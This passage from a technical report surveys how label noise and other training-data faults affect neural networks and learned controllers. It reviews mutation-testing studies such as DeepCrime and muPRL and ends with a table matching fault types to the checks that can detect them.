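| 30% repeated | 98.8% (99.0%) | 86.9% (84.6%) | 92.0% (93.2%) |
| 30% deleted | 98.7% (97.1%) | 82.0% (79.4%) | 88.3% (86.4%) |
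| 30% mislabelled | 97.6% (95.3%) | 79.9% (72.7%) | 91.6% (89.0%) |

The best single network beat the ensemble every time on clean data, but the ensemble was ahead on all three datasets when 30% of labels were wrong. The networks with the highest accuracy on clean data were not necessarily the most resilient. With 80% of labels wrong, every network and the ensemble performed poorly.

In a second study, *The Fault in Our Data Stars* (2022), Chan, Gujarati and colleagues compared five ways to reduce the damage. They used chest X-rays of children with or without pneumonia instead of digits, and changed 10%, 30% or 50% of the training data. In one example, mislabelling 10% of the X-rays lowered a network's accuracy from 90% to 55%. The table shows the accuracy delta for that network and fault under each method.

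| Method | How it works | Accuracy delta |
|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | treats each label as likely instead of certain | 5% |
| Ensemble | lets five different networks vote | 5% |
| Knowledge distillation | trains a network partly on another network's outputs | 13% |
| Robust loss | uses a training measure less sensitive to wrong labels | 15% |
| Label correction | trains a second network on verified examples to correct the labels | 29% |

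Across all the datasets, networks and faults, ensembles were the most resilient and label smoothing came second, but an ensemble of five takes five times as much computation for every decision. Label correction sometimes did better than either. With half the labels wrong, it had the lowest accuracy delta on CIFAR-10 and the X-rays in the configuration shown, but one of the highest on the traffic signs. It is the only one of the five methods that uses independently verified labels.

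Such a method can reduce the number of unsafe controllers without improving the checks. If it neutralises the faults that the checks used to catch and leaves the others, the measured detection rate falls even though the controllers are safer.

### Testing the tests

Mutation testing comes closer to scoring the checks because it uses artificial faults to judge a set of tests. *DeepCrime* (Humbatova, Jahangirova and Tonella, 2021) implements five kinds of fault in the training data, along with others in the training program. It can change labels, delete examples, make rare classes rarer, add noise to the inputs, or copy examples of one class and give the copies another class's label.

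DeepCrime trains 20 networks with a fault and 20 without. A test set detects the fault if the two groups' scores differ significantly (p < 0.05) and the difference is at least half a standard deviation. With only one network in each group, an ordinary difference between training runs could be mistaken for a detection.

The tool leaves out faults that even the training set can't detect. Suppose the training set detects deletions of 5% or more of the data, but the test set only detects deletions of 25% or more. If the largest deletion is 99%, the test set scores (99 − 25)/(99 − 5) = 79%.

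One of the five systems in the experiments was a network that steers a simulated car from camera images. The training set detected wrong labels only when they affected at least about a fifth of the examples in the chosen class. Humbatova and colleagues compared the full set of 2,432 test images with a deliberately weak selection of 1,000. The full set scored 77% and the weak one zero, averaged over the kinds of fault that gave statistically reliable results. An older tool that alters networks after training scored the two sets 20% and 19%, so it would not have revealed how weak the selection was.

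These scores measure average steering errors on separate images. For the braking car, making 1.1% of targets wrong in one region was enough to cause a crash, and a change that small may hardly affect an average. DeepCrime compares 20 faulty networks with 20 clean ones, but someone verifying a real controller usually has only one network and no clean version to compare it with.

Two later studies applied mutation testing to controllers trained by reinforcement learning. *Mutation Testing of Deep Reinforcement Learning Based on Real Faults* (2023) found that testing controllers in modified environments exposed faults that did not appear in the training environments. The result also depended on how a detected fault was defined.

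In *muPRL*, Thomas, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) counted successful and failed closed-loop runs of controllers that balance a pole, land a spacecraft, park a car and move a humanoid robot, all in simulation. For each fault, they trained ten pairs of controllers, one with the fault and one without, using the same random seeds for both. A pair counted as a detection if the faulty controller's success rate was significantly lower than its partner's. They excluded faults that made no detectable difference in the training runs. They also excluded faults that made the controller fail in more than 90% of the situations its partner had mastered, since any test would catch those.

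Thomas and colleagues' weak tests used starting states that the original controllers handled comfortably, and their strong tests used states in which a separate network predicted failure. In the parking task, with one of the two training methods, the weak tests detected 20% of the faulty controllers on average and the strong tests 95%. For controllers with too little training, the weak tests detected none and the strong tests 80%. For the humanoid robot, even the strong tests detected only 17% with one training method and 10% with the other. Passing a closed-loop test therefore means little unless someone has measured what the test can detect. However, all eight kinds of fault were unsuitable training settings. They also proposed faults in the reward, which are closer to wrong targets, but did not implement them because each task would have needed its own code.

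More recent work still uses artificial faults. *Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) uses faults from DeepCrime to evaluate tools that find and repair mistakes in neural networks. *Quality-Driven Selective Mutation for Deep Learning* (2026) covers how to select such faults. *PAVE* (2026) reversed labels in control data and measured the effect on a robot's success rate, but not whether a check would have detected the reversed labels.

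None of these studies injects wrong targets into the training data, trains neural controllers on them and then counts how many unsafe controllers pass a planned set of closed-loop checks. *BADControl* (2026) comes closest. Burbano and colleagues ran their search tool on two cruise controllers that they knew could crash, and it caught only one. But these were conventional controllers, and two cases are far too few to estimate a detection rate.

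### When an ensemble agrees on the wrong command

Chan and colleagues' results might suggest using disagreement among the members of an ensemble as a warning. In one example from their 2021 study, four of seven networks correctly recognised a 70 km/h sign after training with 30% of labels wrong, so the vote was right. With 50% of labels wrong, four misread the sign, but each gave a different wrong answer. A system could detect this disagreement and alert the driver.

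The networks disagreed because the faults were random. Randomly wrong labels give the networks no common wrong answer to learn. If each of five networks is wrong 20% of the time, independently of the others, a majority is wrong only 5.8% of the time, compared with 20% if they all make the same mistakes. Even with random faults, the errors weren't fully independent. With 30% of the photographs deleted, the same combinations of networks tended to misclassify cats.

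All members of these ensembles learned from the same faulty dataset. If five networks of different designs learn from the braking car's original targets, they will probably all brake too late, like the 100 voting networks trained on separate parts of that data, and no disagreement will trigger a warning. An ensemble could expose the fault only if some members learned from targets from a different source, such as a program that uses the measured deceleration.

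In an injection experiment, disagreement might therefore detect many random swaps, most of which leave the car safe, but miss the fault that makes it crash.

### Which checks should catch which faults

The table gives the expected result for each kind of fault, and an injection experiment can test these expectations. "Direct checks" include audits and automatic checks of the targets. The closed-loop column assumes a sound safety property and a plant model with independently measured parameters. A proof must also cover the affected states, and random runs must reach them often enough. The last column assumes that all ensemble members were trained on the same dataset.

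| Fault | Held-out targets from the same source | Direct checks | Closed-loop proof or runs | Disagreement in an ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random wrong targets | yes, if they are more common than the network's usual errors | yes, by comparing neighbours | only if enough lie together to change the learned command | sometimes, where examples are sparse |
| Constant offset | no | yes, if it exceeds the audit's tolerance | yes, if the property limits lasting errors | no |
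| Wrong scale | no | yes, by recomputing with the right units | yes, if the commands become too strong or too weak for the property | no |
| Sign reversal of all targets | no | yes, in almost any sample | yes, in almost any run that needs a correction | no |
| Time misalignment | no | yes, by using the dataset as the controller | yes, if the commands change during the run | no |
| Saturated output | no | yes, if the sample includes extreme commands | yes, if the situation requires an extreme command | no |
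| Failed optimiser output | sometimes, if failures are irregular | yes, with a second solver | yes, if the learned command violates the property | sometimes, if failures are irregular |
| Wrong plant parameter | no | yes, if the reference uses the measured value | yes, if the error exceeds the safety margin | no |
| Fault limited to one region | no, if the network can learn it | yes, if a stratified audit covers the region | proof: yes, if the fault violates the property; runs: easily missed if the region is small | no, if the fault is consistent |
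| Missing examples | no | only by comparing the data with the states that the target source visits | yes, if the network's command there is unsafe | sometimes, because the networks have to guess |
| Duplicated examples | no, and copies can make the error look smaller | yes, by searching for exact copies | only if copies of a wrong target change the learned command | unlikely |
| Deliberate changes | unlikely | yes, by recomputing every target independently | proof: yes, if the changes violate the property; runs: unlikely if the trigger is rare | unlikely |
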